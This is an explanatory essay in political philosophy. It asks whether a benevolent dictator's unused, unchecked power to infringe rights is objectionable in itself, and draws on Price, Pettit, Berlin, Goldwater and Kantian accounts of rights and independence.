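# The objection to benevolent dictatorship from the unchecked power to infringe rights

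## What is the objection to a benevolent dictator who never abuses power?

A benevolent dictator is a ruler who aims at the good of her people and whom no person or institution can check or remove. Most arguments against dictatorship concern what dictators do, such as jailing opponents, enriching their relatives and starting wars. People who object to unchecked power itself grant that a benevolent dictator will do none of this, but they hold that her ability to infringe people's rights whenever she likes is a fault in her rule even if she never uses it.

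English parliamentarians used this idea against Charles I in the 1620s, and the minister and philosopher Richard Price used it against British rule in America in the 1770s. Since the 1990s, political philosophers have revived it under the name of republicanism, a tradition of thinking about freedom that has nothing to do with any present-day party.

Suppose a ruler called the Regent commands the army, appoints and dismisses the judges, and makes law by decree. For thirty years she has respected every citizen's rights, and editors attack her policies in print without fear. Her subjects can exercise what philosophers call the basic liberties, the choices (such as speech, movement and association) in which each citizen should be equally secure. But they may not be secure in them, because if she decided tomorrow to close a newspaper, soldiers would close it, a judge would approve, and the editor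 would have nowhere to appeal.

The objection to her rule runs as follows:

1. The Regent can infringe any citizen's rights at will.
2. Nobody can stop her or hold her to account.
3. Being subject to a power of this kind is objectionable in itself.
4. So the Regent's rule is objectionable, even if she never uses the power.

To infringe a right is to act against what the right requires, with or without a justification. A ruler who confines a healthy family during an epidemic infringes their right of movement, even if she has excellent reasons. Premise 1 is about capacity, meaning what an agent can do if she so decides, while the thirty good years are a record of exercise, meaning what she does. Under Premise 2, she faces no external constraint, meaning no limit that is independent of her own goodwill. Her conscience restrains her, and perhaps her habits do too, but these are internal constraints.

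The example makes the first two premises true by construction, so nearly all the dispute is about premise 3. "In itself" means that the objection must not depend on anything the power is likely to lead to. "Objectionable" is deliberately a fairly weak word. Someone could accept the whole argument and still prefer the Regent to a civil war, or to an elected parliament that governs atrociously, but she could not say that the Regent's rule leaves nothing to object to. Instrumentalists, who think the best form of government is whichever produces the best results, have an obvious reason to doubt premise 3, since a power that nobody uses seems to produce no results.

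Republicans call power arbitrary, or uncontrolled, when its holder can use it at will, without a check from the people subject to it. The Regent's power is arbitrary in this sense even though she is highly predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who learns to predict his master's moods. The master's conduct looks less random to him, but the master's power over him is as arbitrary as before.

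Such a power enables its holder to interfere with other people. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, lists three forms of interference: removing a person's option, penalising it, or misrepresenting it. Every government interferes in this sense. A law against theft, for example, penalises an option, though it infringes nobody's rights. Domination is subjection to another agent's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the agent uses it. Pettit and other republicans identify freedom with non-domination, the absence of domination, and this is one ground for premise 3. Other philosophers look for a ground in rights themselves, or in what Niko Kolodny calls subordination, which is standing as an inferior to another person in a social hierarchy.

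### Two meanings of "power"

"The power to infringe rights" can mean a legal position or the practical ability to infringe them, for example by commanding soldiers. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) clarified the legal meaning by breaking rights down into simpler elements, and the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* follow his scheme. One person has a claim against another when the other owes her a duty. A power, in Hohfeld's sense, is the ability to change someone's claims, duties or other legal positions. For example, a ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives him a new duty. A person has an immunity when another party has no power to change her legal position on some matter. Under the Constitution, the US Congress cannot impose on Americans a duty to kneel daily before a cross, so they have an immunity against Congress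 on that point.

Suppose the Regent's legal code forbids anyone, herself included, to seize a printing press without a trial. The editor then has a valid claim that she leave his press alone, but he has no immunity from losing that claim, because she can rewrite the code whenever she likes. His claim against her, like his claims against his neighbours and the police, lasts only as long as she lets it stand.

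If the Regent repeals the legal protection before she takes the press, the seizure infringes no legal right. So the rights in premise 1 have to include moral rights, which people have regardless of the law. The seizure still infringes the moral right that the repealed law protected.

The other kind of power is the practical ability to violate a right with impunity. It requires armed men who obey and courts that do not intervene, but no legal competence. For example, a general who has carried out a coup may leave the old constitution formally in force. Every citizen then keeps a full set of immunities on paper, and all the general's orders are legally void, but his troops carry them out.

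A state can also have legal competence without practical ability. Price described how this happens in *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty, the Principles of Government*, his 1776 pamphlet on the American war. He imagined a province with its own assembly, governor, judges and juries, subject to the supreme legislature of a distant state. When the distant state passes laws the province hates, the assembly protests, magistrates will not enforce the laws and juries will not convict under them, until the laws become "forms and empty sounds". To get its way, the distant state must then acquire the practical ability it lacks. It makes the governor and judges depend on it for their pay, changes how jurors are chosen, moves trials out of the province and restricts public meetings. Finally, it sends troops. Price thought that exactly this had happened in Massachusetts.

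The Regent has both the legal competence to infringe rights and an army to do it with, so removing only one of these would not be enough. A charter of rights that she could not lawfully amend would end her legal competence but leave her the army, and after a mutiny she would still have her legal competence.

### Four other complaints about dictators

Price's pamphlets contain four familiar worries that are easy to confuse with this objection. The first is that power corrupts. Price wrote that nothing intoxicates the human mind so much. The second is that a good ruler may have a bad heir, and Price compared hereditary subjects to cattle that pass from one owner to the next. The third is that rulers know too little about the people they govern. Price argued that a state governing another across an ocean cannot see the suffering it causes or judge the circumstances of the people there, and one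 person governing millions has a similar difficulty. The fourth is that the people never agreed to be ruled this way.

We can distinguish these worries by asking what would remove each one. If the Regent were immortal, there would be no successor to worry about. If she were also well informed, the worry about ignorance would disappear, provided that she knew what her subjects wanted as well as what the harvest was. But she could still become corrupt, because knowledge does not prevent corruption and an immortal ruler has more time to become corrupt. Removing that worry requires the separate assumption that she will never abuse her position, which people who press the objection from unchecked power grant at the outset.

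Her subjects also still have not consented to her rule, and her immortality makes this worse, since each new generation grows up to find her already in charge. A vote could supply their consent. Suppose that every twenty years all her adult subjects vote on whether they accept her rule, and all vote yes. If the vote could remove her, it would be a check on her power, and she would no longer be a dictator in the sense defined above. If it merely records their approval, she has their consent, but premises 1 and 2 are as true as before. Price did not think consent could solve the problem. In his view, a people that signed away its power of self-government would bind at most the individuals who signed, and their descendants could take it back.

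Even if the Regent lived forever, had full information, could not be corrupted and had the approval of all her subjects, she could still infringe the rights of any of them at will, and nobody could stop her. Premise 3 is about what may still seem wrong in this case. Readers who no longer feel that anything is wrong were probably troubled by one of the four other worries, most likely corruption. It is a serious question whether anyone's unease is wholly independent of the chance of abuse.

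### Price and the American colonies

Price wrote about a real case of power held in reserve. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but also passed the Declaratory Act, which asserted its right to make laws binding the colonists "in all cases whatever". In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit describes Parliament as a boss who happened to be behaving kindly, but many colonists objected to having a boss at all. Joseph Priestley, a friend of Price's, argued in 1769 that the power to make the Americans pay one penny was also the power to make them pay their last penny.

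Defenders of Parliament used milder language than the Act, claiming only a right to tax and a general supremacy. Price argued that this amounted to the same thing. The colonists could never judge how far the authority over them reached, because letting them judge would end that authority. So if some of their property was at Britain's discretion, all of it was. This argument holds whatever the size of the tax, even if it is zero.

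Price could compare such a ruler with Britain's own king. In a 1759 thanksgiving sermon, *Britain's Happiness, and the Proper Improvement of it*, he told his congregation that the King himself "has not power" to make the smallest infringement on any subject's liberty. He was congratulating them on this limit to the King's power, not merely on the King's restraint.

Price gives the general form of the argument in *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty* (1777), a reply to his critics. He distinguishes a free government from one under which people happen to enjoy freedom. Even the most despotic state may leave its subjects alone, but their liberty then depends on a will they do not control, or on some accidental mildness in the administration, and is "an indulgence of a precarious nature". He makes the same claim about private life, where a person who has a master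 is not free, however fair and kind the master is. He concludes that a liberty any human power can revoke at will has become a kind of slavery. A free constitution does not help a community if another state can suspend or overrule it. Price is asking for what Hohfeld calls immunities.

He supports this by comparing freedom to virtue. A person might do virtuous things by luck, so she is virtuous only if she has a settled character that ensures she does them. Similarly, a people is free when no power exists that could take its liberty away, and being treated well for a time doesn't show whether it is free.

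The comparison is a good one, but it fits the Regent awkwardly because her mildness comes from exactly the settled character that Price admires. Her subjects' liberties are about as likely to last as any in the world. They are precarious only in the older sense of the word, which comes from the Latin for something obtained by entreaty and held at another's pleasure. Price's argument therefore applies to her only if it is objectionable to hold liberties at another's pleasure even when they are unlikely to be lost.

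Price is not consistent on this point. A few pages later, when he turns from what liberty is to what it is worth, his first reason for valuing free government is that it alone gives security against oppression. He says that subjection to God amounts to complete freedom, since God cannot oppress anyone. He adds that if some men were so wise and good that we could rely on them completely, they "could not possess too much power", and anyone who loved liberty would hurry to accept their rule. Taken at face value, this implies that lovers of liberty should welcome the Regent's rule. The two passages can't be reconciled by saying that subjects of perfect rulers would lack liberty but miss nothing of value, because Price calls subjection to God freedom. He probably never needed to choose between the objection to mastery and the fear of abuse, because he was sure that no such men existed, and so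 both always led him to the same conclusion. He is an early and unusually explicit source for premise 3, but not a consistent one.

Price recognized that unchecked power comes in degrees. Old laws and customs may protect people even under an absolute monarch, but he argued that they do so because the monarch is afraid to break them, which means the people still have some control. If the Regent held back even partly because she feared riots, premise 2 would be partly false. Few real dictators are as secure as she is, and the objection applies to each in proportion to how unchecked their power is.

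### The slave of a kind master

The comparison with masters and slaves was already ancient when Price used it. In his 2001 lecture *A Third Concept of Liberty*, the historian Quentin Skinner traces it to the opening of the Digest, a compilation of Roman law. There the jurists divide all people into the free and the slaves, and define slavery as an institution by which someone is, contrary to nature, subject to the dominion of someone else. A slave is *sub potestate*, within another's power, while a free person is *sui iuris*, able to act in her own right.

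A slave is by definition within his master's power, and a gentle master has that power as completely as a brutal one. Pettit imagines a master who is gullible as well as kind, so that the slave can outwit him and do nearly anything he wants. Even then, the slave does everything only because the master lets him. In *Liberty as Independence* (2025), Skinner applies the same reasoning to politics. He argues that people under an enlightened despot may meet very little restraint but remain unfree, because all their choices depend on the despot's permission, spoken or silent.

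Medieval English lawyers borrowed the Roman definitions, and members of the early Stuart parliaments took them from the lawyers. These members had many actual abuses to complain of, including forced loans and imprisonment without stated cause. As Skinner reads them, the theory behind the king's prerogative troubled them more, because if he could take their liberties away with impunity, those liberties were licences rather than rights.

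The objection draws on two different claims. The first is that people who know they depend on a ruler's will flatter the ruler and watch their words. Tacitus describes Roman senators competing to flatter the emperor Tiberius although nobody had threatened them, because they knew what he could do. The second is that the existence of such a power takes freedom away, even if no one thinks about it. The Regent's subjects may trust her so completely that they neither flatter her nor watch their words. In that case the first claim gives little reason to object to her rule, and the objection has to rest on the second.

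According to Skinner, the idea of liberty as independence prevailed in the English-speaking world until the last decades of the eighteenth century. It was then displaced by the view that people are free so long as nobody restrains them, which implies that the Regent's subjects are free wherever she leaves them alone. Skinner attributes the change to alarm at the democratic demands of the American and French revolutions, while other historians have pointed to the growth of commerce. In *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, a commentary on Skinner's book, Laborde (2025) notes that pamphlets by Price and Thomas Paine, which called subjection to Britain slavery, helped to provoke the reaction.

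Price's critics ridiculed the language of slavery, and they had a point. Enslaved people were property whose owners could sell them, break up their families and kill them. Laborde argues that reflections on the dependence of a kind master's slave were oddly remote from these facts and may have helped to hide them. Skinner concedes that some of the writers he studies drastically understated the horror. Most people are certain that the kind master's slave is wronged, but much of that certainty may come from knowing what slavery was like. The Regent's subjects own property, marry as they please and cannot be sold. They resemble the slave only in being subject to unchecked power, so the example is weaker evidence than it first appears that such power is itself a wrong.

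Roman law does not contain premise 3 either. The Romans prized independence and kept slaves. *Conflicting ideas of liberty*, a review of Skinner's book in Engelsberg Ideas, observes that one can hold both that liberty is independence and that it is a privilege for the few. The jurists explained what it is to have a master, but the objection also needs a reason why nobody should have one. Price's reason was that adults are naturally equal, in the sense that no adult is by nature the subject of another. He wrote that greater strength or knowledge may give someone influence over others but gives no authority, and that a person who receives benefits owes her benefactor gratitude but not obedience as to a master. By that reasoning, the Regent's subjects owe her gratitude for thirty years of good government, but she has no right to rule them.

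## Does a power that is never used make people less free?

Republicans say that it does, and they base premise 3 on this claim. The best-known opposing account of freedom is Isaiah Berlin's. His *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), the revised text of his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, distinguishes a "negative" sense of the word from a "positive" one. In the negative sense, people are free to the degree that nobody interferes with what they could otherwise do. Only obstacles that come from other people reduce this freedom, so someone is no less free because she can't jump more than ten feet in the air.

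In the positive sense, to be free is to be one's own master. Isaiah Berlin thought this ideal very different from negative freedom. In a 1962 television interview (reproduced on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's page about *Two Concepts of Liberty*), he explained that if all that matters is that I, my representatives or my nation do the controlling, then the amount of control is comparatively unimportant. He saw no way to reconcile the two views, and sympathized mostly with the negative one.

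Berlin accepted that people can be freer under a despot than in a democracy, a consequence of the negative view that many liberals would rather avoid. Negative freedom depends only on how far government interferes with people, which is a separate question from who governs them. A liberal-minded despot may allow his subjects many liberties that a democracy would take away, and they are freer under him if he curbs their liberty less. In a footnote, Berlin suggested that creative people and minorities may have suffered less persecution in the Prussia of Frederick the Great than in many democracies. He did not think this excused despots in general, since such a ruler might still be unjust or encourage the wildest inequalities. He also allowed that self-government may, on the whole, protect civil liberties better than other systems do, but he denied that self-government and liberty were necessarily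 connected.

The Regent is an improved version of Berlin's despot. If Berlin is right about freedom, her subjects are as free as the citizens of a democracy with the same laws. They might worry about what she will do next year, but they could not complain that her power makes them less free now.

### Learning to like prison and charming the doorkeeper

In a 2011 article, *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference*, Philip Pettit argues in reply that Berlin's reason for rejecting a weaker view of freedom also counts against Berlin's own view.

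Pettit finds the weaker view in Thomas Hobbes, who held that a free man is one whom nothing hinders from doing what he has a will to do. On this view, a prisoner who wants to leave is unfree because the walls stop her. But if she teaches herself to like prison and no longer wants to leave, nothing stops her from doing what she wants. By Hobbes's standard, she has then made herself free while still locked in her cell.

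Berlin thought this absurd. In the section of the lecture called "The Retreat to the Inner Citadel", he describes people who escape a tyrant's threats by ceasing to care about their property, their liberty or even their families. He compares them to a man who deals with a wounded leg by cutting it off. He wrote that such self-denial might bring serenity, but he could not see how it enlarged anyone's liberty. Yet his own 1958 text had tied freedom to the fulfilment of desires, which left it open to the same objection, and he corrected this in 1969. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, credits the objection to critics of the original lecture, such as Benn and Weinstein.

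His own metaphor of doors is the easiest way to explain his correction. A choice is like a corridor with one door for each option. For a person to be free, Hobbes requires only that the door she pushes on be open, while Berlin requires that all of them be open, including those she doesn't want to go through. The prisoner, on Berlin's view, gains no freedom by learning to like her cell, because the door to the street is still locked.

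Pettit now puts a doorkeeper in the corridor, who can shut any door whenever he likes. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a choice is free whenever all its doors are open.
2. The doorkeeper dislikes a certain woman and is going to shut one of her doors. By step 1, her choice is unfree.
3. She flatters him until he likes her, and he leaves all the doors open. By step 1, her choice is now free.
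4. So she has made herself free by flattery, although the doorkeeper has exactly the power he had before.
5. But people can't make themselves free by ingratiating themselves with the powerful, just as prisoners can't make themselves free by learning to like prison.
6. So step 1 is false. A free choice requires open doors and also the absence of a doorkeeper.

The doorkeeper who likes her still has what Pettit calls standby control. He does nothing while he is content with her choices, but he would step in if that changed. She can walk through a door only because he lets her. Berlin's account keeps her freedom from depending on her own preferences but still lets it depend on the doorkeeper's. Pettit therefore requires that a person be able to take the option she prefers, whatever she prefers and whatever anyone else would prefer her to do.

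Suppose a newspaper editor under the Regent can attack the government's budget tomorrow, praise it or ignore it, and she wants to attack it. Hobbes would call her free because nothing will stop the attack, and Berlin would call her free because nothing would stop her from choosing any of the three. In Pettit's view she is unfree, because the Regent could close the paper whichever she chose. She is unfree even though the Regent thinks editors should make up their own minds, because she then does so because the Regent wants her to. Pettit also considers a wife unfree if culture or law gives her husband powers that she lacks, and employees unfree if their employer can fire them at will, even if the husband or employer would rather not have that power.

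### Why doesn't flattery make people free?

Most people will accept step 5, but there are two quite different reasons for accepting it. Pettit's is that the doorkeeper still has his power. The other is that if a woman has to flatter the doorkeeper to get through, he has closed the option of getting through without flattering him, which is an option like any other. So Berlin can say that she got some options by giving up others, and that she would be freer if she could be rude. He need not say that flattery has made her free. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a view close to Berlin's, say something similar about slaves who avoid punishment by being subservient.

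We can separate the two reasons with a case in which the woman does not have to do anything to win or keep the doorkeeper's favour. Suppose he would have stopped her yesterday, but today he wakes up feeling friendly towards her for no particular reason, and would let her through even if she insulted him. It does not seem absurd to say that she is freer today. Pettit would say that she is only luckier, and he may be right, but the comparison with the prisoner no longer supports him. A prisoner who learns to like her cell is still locked in, because only her attitude has changed, whereas the doorkeeper's change of mind opens a door that would otherwise have been shut to the woman.

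Gaining freedom by persuasion isn't absurd either. If a prisoner persuades her jailer to unlock the cell, she is clearly then free to walk out. Pettit can fairly answer that the jailer still has the key, but the argument was supposed to settle whether the jailer takes away her freedom just by keeping the key, without using it.

The Regent resembles the friendly doorkeeper much more than the flattered one. Her critics have attacked her in print for thirty years and she has not punished them, so nobody needs to flatter her. The argument from flattery is therefore much weaker against her than against ordinary despots, whose goodwill people have to earn. Still, anyone who thinks the flatterer is unfree *because the doorkeeper could still shut the door* must also call the Regent's subjects unfree. But a reader who was troubled only by the grovelling can accept step 5 and still call them free.

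### What counts as domination?

Pettit's best-known definition of domination comes from his 1997 book *Republicanism*. Mantzavinos (2021), in *A Dialogue on Republicanism*, restates it in an invented lunch conversation between Pettit and a student. One agent dominates another to the extent that

1. she is able to interfere with the other,
2. she can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect particular choices that are otherwise open to the other.

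The first part is about capacity, so a ruler's good record makes no difference to it. The third part makes domination relative to particular choices. A husband who has an unchecked say over his wife's money but none over her religion would dominate her only where money is concerned. The Regent can interfere in almost everything.

The second part caused the most trouble. In 1997 Pettit counted interference as arbitrary unless something forced the interfering party to track the interests and ideas of the people affected. The word "forced" is essential because the Regent does track her subjects' interests, and does so better than most parliaments. A reader who overlooked the word would conclude that she dominates nobody.

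In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" for two reasons. "Arbitrary" suggests a ruler who breaks the rules, but a ruler who follows rules that she alone can change also dominates. The word also suggests wrongdoing, and Pettit wanted a definition that people could apply without first agreeing on which uses of power are wrong. Under the new wording, the Regent dominates her subjects because they have no control over her, however good her decisions are.

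Pettit reworded his definition of domination again in 2024. It is now the ability to interfere "on a relatively discretionary basis", which means with little or no difficulty or danger. Domination in this sense comes in degrees. It can last a few minutes, like a mugger's power over his victim, while an employer's may last for years. It can involve different kinds of interference, such as removing an option, lying about it, or imposing a heavy or light penalty. It can also face many obstacles or few. The Regent's power is about as great as power can be by nearly all these measures, since it is permanent, includes every kind of interference and meets no obstacles.

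All these versions hold that only an external constraint can remove domination, and the case against benevolent rulers rests mainly on this requirement. A ruler's conscience is not an external constraint, because it belongs to the same will that the subjects depend on. Mantzavinos illustrates this with one of Pettit's favourite examples, Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and denies her almost nothing, but nineteenth-century law gives him enormous power over her. If he turned against her, she could do nothing to protect her freedom to do as she likes. Even more kindness from him would not make her less dominated, but a different marriage law would. Likewise, if the Regent swore on television never to close a newspaper, editors would be just as dominated, however sincere her oath. A court would make them less dominated if it could overrule her and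 the army obeyed it. But courts and armies also consist of people who might misuse their power, and Thomas Simpson has argued that on these terms nobody could ever be free.

Pettit's 2024 account allows domination to vary with how congenial the powerful agent finds intrusion, which fits badly with this requirement. If hating bullying makes a person less able to bully, then the Regent's good character does reduce her domination, and a ruler with a strong enough conscience would hardly dominate at all. Pettit could avoid this by saying that her distaste makes her less likely to interfere but no less able to. That seems the better course for him, because otherwise a conscience and a court would differ only in degree as checks on power.

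### The eyeball test

No society can protect everyone against every possible interference, so republicans need a way to judge how much protection is enough. Pettit proposes the eyeball test, under which people are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, or at least without any such reason that comes from an imbalance in the power to interfere.

The test must specify how wide a range of choices people should have and how well the law should protect those choices. Pettit includes choices that everyone can make at the same time without spoiling them for one another. This excludes driving on whichever side of the road one likes, because others could not safely do the same, and addressing a meeting whenever one likes, because there would be no pleasure in speaking if everyone spoke at once. Rules of the road and rules of debate turn these into liberties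 that everyone can enjoy together. The legal safeguards should be strong enough that nobody has to be wary of anyone else. Some people could still own private planes while others take the bus, though Pettit thinks this protection will require a good deal of redistribution.

Pettit's test depends on the reasons people have, not on how they feel. A fully protected person is free even if she is too timid to meet anyone's gaze, and staring everybody down does not stop an unprotected person from being dominated. So even if the Regent's subjects seem at ease with her, that would not show that they are free.

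The Regent's subjects have a wide range of liberties, and her courts protect each subject against the others, but nothing protects them against her. Pettit would certainly want the test to condemn her rule for that, but it is not obvious that it does. People normally have good reason to fear something only if there is some chance it will happen, and good reason to defer to someone only if deference will gain or prevent something. By assumption, the Regent will never abuse her position, and she does not reward flatterers or punish critics. If her subjects know all this, they seem to have no good reason to fear her or defer to her.

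Pettit could reply that no real subject can know this much about a ruler. That is true, and it makes the test a good one for real politics. But this reply makes the complaint depend on uncertainty about what the ruler will do, and premise 3 is supposed to hold without that uncertainty. He could also say that the Regent's unchecked power is in itself a good reason for deference. The Regent would then fail the test, but only because the test already assumes premise 3, so the result could not be evidence for that premise. Pettit designed the eyeball test for relations among citizens and has a separate test for their relation to the state, but the difficulty arises for any test that relies on people's reasons for fear.

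### Is a kind master interfering all along?

Republicans also argue from slavery. If a slave's master is kind enough, nobody interferes with the slave. By Berlin's standard the slave would then be free, which is absurd. Some of Berlin's defenders accept that such a slave might escape actual interference, but say he is unfree because interference is still likely. Goldwater thinks they concede too much, because a slave can no more have a non-interfering master than a prisoner can have a non-interfering cell.

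Goldwater argues that walls and laws interfere all the time with everyone whose options they close. If the walls of a cell interfered with a prisoner only when she pushed against them, she could free herself by sitting still, which is as absurd as freeing herself by learning to like prison. Similarly, if a law interfered with people only when the police arrested them, anyone could be free to do an illegal thing simply by not doing it. The mistake lay in the extra assumption that interference happens only at such moments, not in the idea that freedom is non-interference.

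Goldwater argues that the wall interferes with the prisoner even if she never tries to leave, against the objection that it only would interfere if she tried. Glass is fragile even when it is not breaking, and a wall is likewise impenetrable when nobody is touching it. The wall's actual solidity explains why the prisoner would fail if she tried to leave. So the interference is actual, although the choice it prevents is merely possible.

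This is persuasive about prisons, and it probably works for slaves too. The law that made someone a slave typically prevented him from leaving, owning property in his own right or refusing to be sold. A kind master might not enforce all of this, but the law still took those options away. If so, Berlin can call the slave unfree after all. And because being a slave involves this interference by definition, the slave is necessarily unfree. This explanation therefore avoids Pettit's main complaint against explanations based on likelihood, which is that they make the slave's unfreedom contingent.

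It does not follow that Berlin can call the Regent's subjects unfree. A prison wall would stop anyone who tried to leave, but nothing will stop the editor if she tries to print her attack on the budget. Soldiers would close the paper if the Regent ordered it, but the Regent isn't going to. So even on Goldwater's wide understanding of interference, nobody is interfering with the editor. And if slaves are unfree because the law closes so many options to them, their unfreedom is no evidence about the Regent's subjects, who have those options. Goldwater has therefore taken away Pettit's most vivid example, but Pettit can still use the example of a doorkeeper beside an open door, and a defender of non-interference has to say that the doorkeeper makes no difference to freedom.

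Pettit also argues that his view explains how good laws can make people free. A law that citizens control interferes with them but does not dominate them. Goldwater replies that non-interference can explain this too, because a law may interfere a little and prevent much more interference by others, just as a utilitarian would accept some pain for more pleasure. Suppose, however, that the Regent and a neighbouring democracy have identical laws against assault, enforced equally well. By Goldwater's method of counting interference, the two laws do the same for people's freedom. For Pettit, the Regent's law protects her subjects from one another but leaves them subject to her unchecked power.

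### Freedom or standing?

Pettit holds that a convict serving a sentence can still count as a free person, as long as the system that protects everyone else also protects her in the same way. But his theory implies that the editor under the Regent is not a free person, even though she travels where she likes and prints what she likes. Most people would surely say that the convict is the one who has lost her freedom. Goldwater takes imprisonment to be a central example of being unfree and thinks it is a serious problem for a theory to deny this.

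Pettit can explain this verdict by distinguishing the freedom of a choice from the freedom of a person. A prison sentence takes away many choices, but being a free person is a status, like that of the *liber*, or citizen, in Rome. The convict still has that status because her jailers answer to the law, and the editor lacks it because the Regent answers to nobody. This explanation is consistent and identifies a real difference between the two women, but it suggests that the editor lacks something closer to civic standing than to what people ordinarily mean by freedom.

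Berlin's general answer to arguments of this type was that "everything is what it is" and "liberty is liberty, not equality or fairness or justice". He did not object to people giving up some liberty for a fairer society, only to their claiming that they had gained a different sort of liberty by doing so. He could likewise agree with republicans that a ruler ought to be accountable, but deny that this has anything to do with how free her subjects are.

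Pettit thinks the theories of Hobbes, Berlin and the republicans all fit ordinary usage of the word "freedom" well enough, so its meaning does not settle the dispute. He thinks we should choose between them by asking which makes freedom important and demanding enough to guide the design of institutions. He says that non-interference does not amount to much when it depends on the grace of a doorkeeper. He also suggests that Berlin might have come to agree, since Berlin once wrote that a free person needs "room within which I am legally accountable to no one for my movements". People would be accountable to a doorkeeper even if he never acted.

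That is a sensible way to choose between theories, but it gives republicans less than they need here. A more demanding ideal is better only if the extra demand is for something worth having. Under most doorkeepers, liberties don't amount to much, because people will sooner or later lose them or have to beg for them. But the Regent's subjects have said and printed whatever they wanted for thirty years. Pettit has to show that the absence of a doorkeeper matters even in their case. He can't show this by claiming that freedom requires it if he chose that account of freedom because the absence of a doorkeeper matters.

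Later in the lecture, Berlin discusses people who would rather be governed badly by members of their own group, who at least see them as equals, than be treated well and tolerantly by someone above them. They often call what they want liberty, but Berlin thinks they are really asking for status and recognition, and he does not regard this as foolish. If he is right, the Regent's subjects are free, and their complaint is about their status relative to her.

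## Could the wrong lie in rights or equality instead of freedom?

Even if Berlin is right and the Regent's subjects are perfectly free, premise 3 could be true for another reason. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that every human being has a right to be independent of other people's choices. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, holds that everyone has a claim not to be another person's inferior. Kant calls his right a right to freedom, but the case for it does not depend on Pettit's account of when a choice is free. Someone who prefers Berlin's use of "freedom" could rename Kant's right and keep the argument.

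### Kant on paternal government

Kant defined this right in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", as far as this is compatible with the same independence for everyone else under a universal law. He thought people have it simply because they are human, and he meant to derive all their other rights from it. Love (2025) explains it in *The Right to Freedom* as a right to direct one's own will and nobody else's. A law against assault takes some freedom in Berlin's sense from attackers to give more to their victims. But it takes no freedom in Kant's sense from attackers, because they never had a right to decide what happens to someone else's body. Everyone can therefore have Kant's kind of freedom in full at the same time.

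Kant's *Theory and Practice* (1793) applies the idea to benevolent rulers. It describes a paternal government, which treats its subjects as a father treats young children. The subjects rely on the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because it leaves the subjects with no rights. He thinks people who are capable of having rights need what he calls a patriotic government, even if their ruler is benevolent. Under such a government everyone, including the head of state, may defend the commonwealth's rights through laws of the general will, but nobody may use the commonwealth as he pleases.

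Only part of this charge applies to the Regent. Her subjects do depend on her kindness, but while she aims at their good, she lets them seek it in their own way and has never forced anyone to be healthy or devout. *Despotism*, an entry in a lexicon of Kant's terms, explains that he also used the word "despotism" for any government in which the same person makes the laws and carries them out. The Regent is a despot in that sense, however liberal her laws are.

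Kant's reason for caring who makes the laws is roughly this:

1. A public law settles what everyone may and may not do, so its source must be incapable of wronging anyone.
2. People cannot wrong themselves, but one person who decides for another can wrong him.
3. So if one person made the laws, a further law would have to limit what she could enact.
4. So no individual can legislate for a commonwealth. Only the united will of the whole people can.

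The second step is doubtful when applied to a whole people, because majorities can wrong minorities. But the third step describes the Regent's position exactly. No law limits what she can enact, so a decree that wronged the editor would be as valid as any other.

Kant also argued that people cannot consent to such a position. A contract in which someone gave up all his rights and kept only duties would take away his right to make contracts, so it would cancel itself. If the Regent's subjects really have no rights, a unanimous vote in her favour would not remove the wrong.

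She could quote a good deal of the same essay in her defence. Kant says that the law may coerce everyone except the head of state, because anyone who could coerce him would be the real head of state, and the same question would then arise about that person. His test of a just law is whether a whole people could possibly agree to it, which a conscientious ruler can work out alone. If the law passes, her subjects must obey it even if they would vote against it. He also denies the vote to women, servants and most wage labourers, so much of the population of his ideal state would live under laws that others could change without their votes.

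Widmer's article *Kant's republican account of citizenship* (2025), followed by the book *Kant's Republic* (2026), attributes Kant's restriction on voting to a republican aim: to secure a state with non-arbitrary laws and citizens able to contest domination. It does not excuse his prejudices about sex and class. Love concedes that Kant arguably did not think the right to freedom requires democratic procedures. The case against the Regent therefore rests more on the views of present-day Kantians than on Kant's own.

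### Are rights that someone can cancel really rights?

Arthur Ripstein is the most influential of these Kantians. His *Force and Freedom* (2009) reconstructs Kant's political philosophy from the single right to independence. Valentini's *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom* gives two of Ripstein's examples. If Sam opens a shop beside John's and undersells him, John may be ruined, but Sam hasn't wronged him, because John still decides what to do with what he has. But a slave with a generous master is wronged however well he lives, because his decisions need his master's authorisation. For Ripstein, justice concerns how people stand towards one another, so the Regent can't answer a complaint about her position by pointing to how well her subjects live.

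Love explains why it is wrong for a ruler to make law alone. Some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, have a fairly definite content before any legislation. Others do not, because nothing in human nature settles who owns a field or which side of the road to drive on, so someone has to decide. If one person can decide such things for everybody, she is to that extent their master. The decision has to come from a will that represents all of them equally, and many Kantians conclude that this requires democracy. Mikalsen (2025), in *Redistribution in the Kantian State*, adds that for Kantian republicans public authority is part of what freedom from a master consists in, so they would not treat it merely as a means of protecting that freedom.

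One might then claim that the Regent's subjects have no real rights. A right is supposed to limit what other people may do to its holder, regardless of what they want, but the editor's right to her press does not limit the Regent, who can cancel it. *Democratic Law in the State of Nature*, a 2026 essay on the Blog of the APA, makes one of the strongest versions of this claim, proposing that legal rights either are democratic "or they are not rights at all".

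That is too strong. If a burglar takes the editor's press, she can sue him and win, which a slave typically could not do. More accurately, she has rights against everyone except the Regent. The complaint has to be that one person can change everyone else's rights without giving them a say. It can't just be that her rights can be changed, since every parliament can change the law of property.

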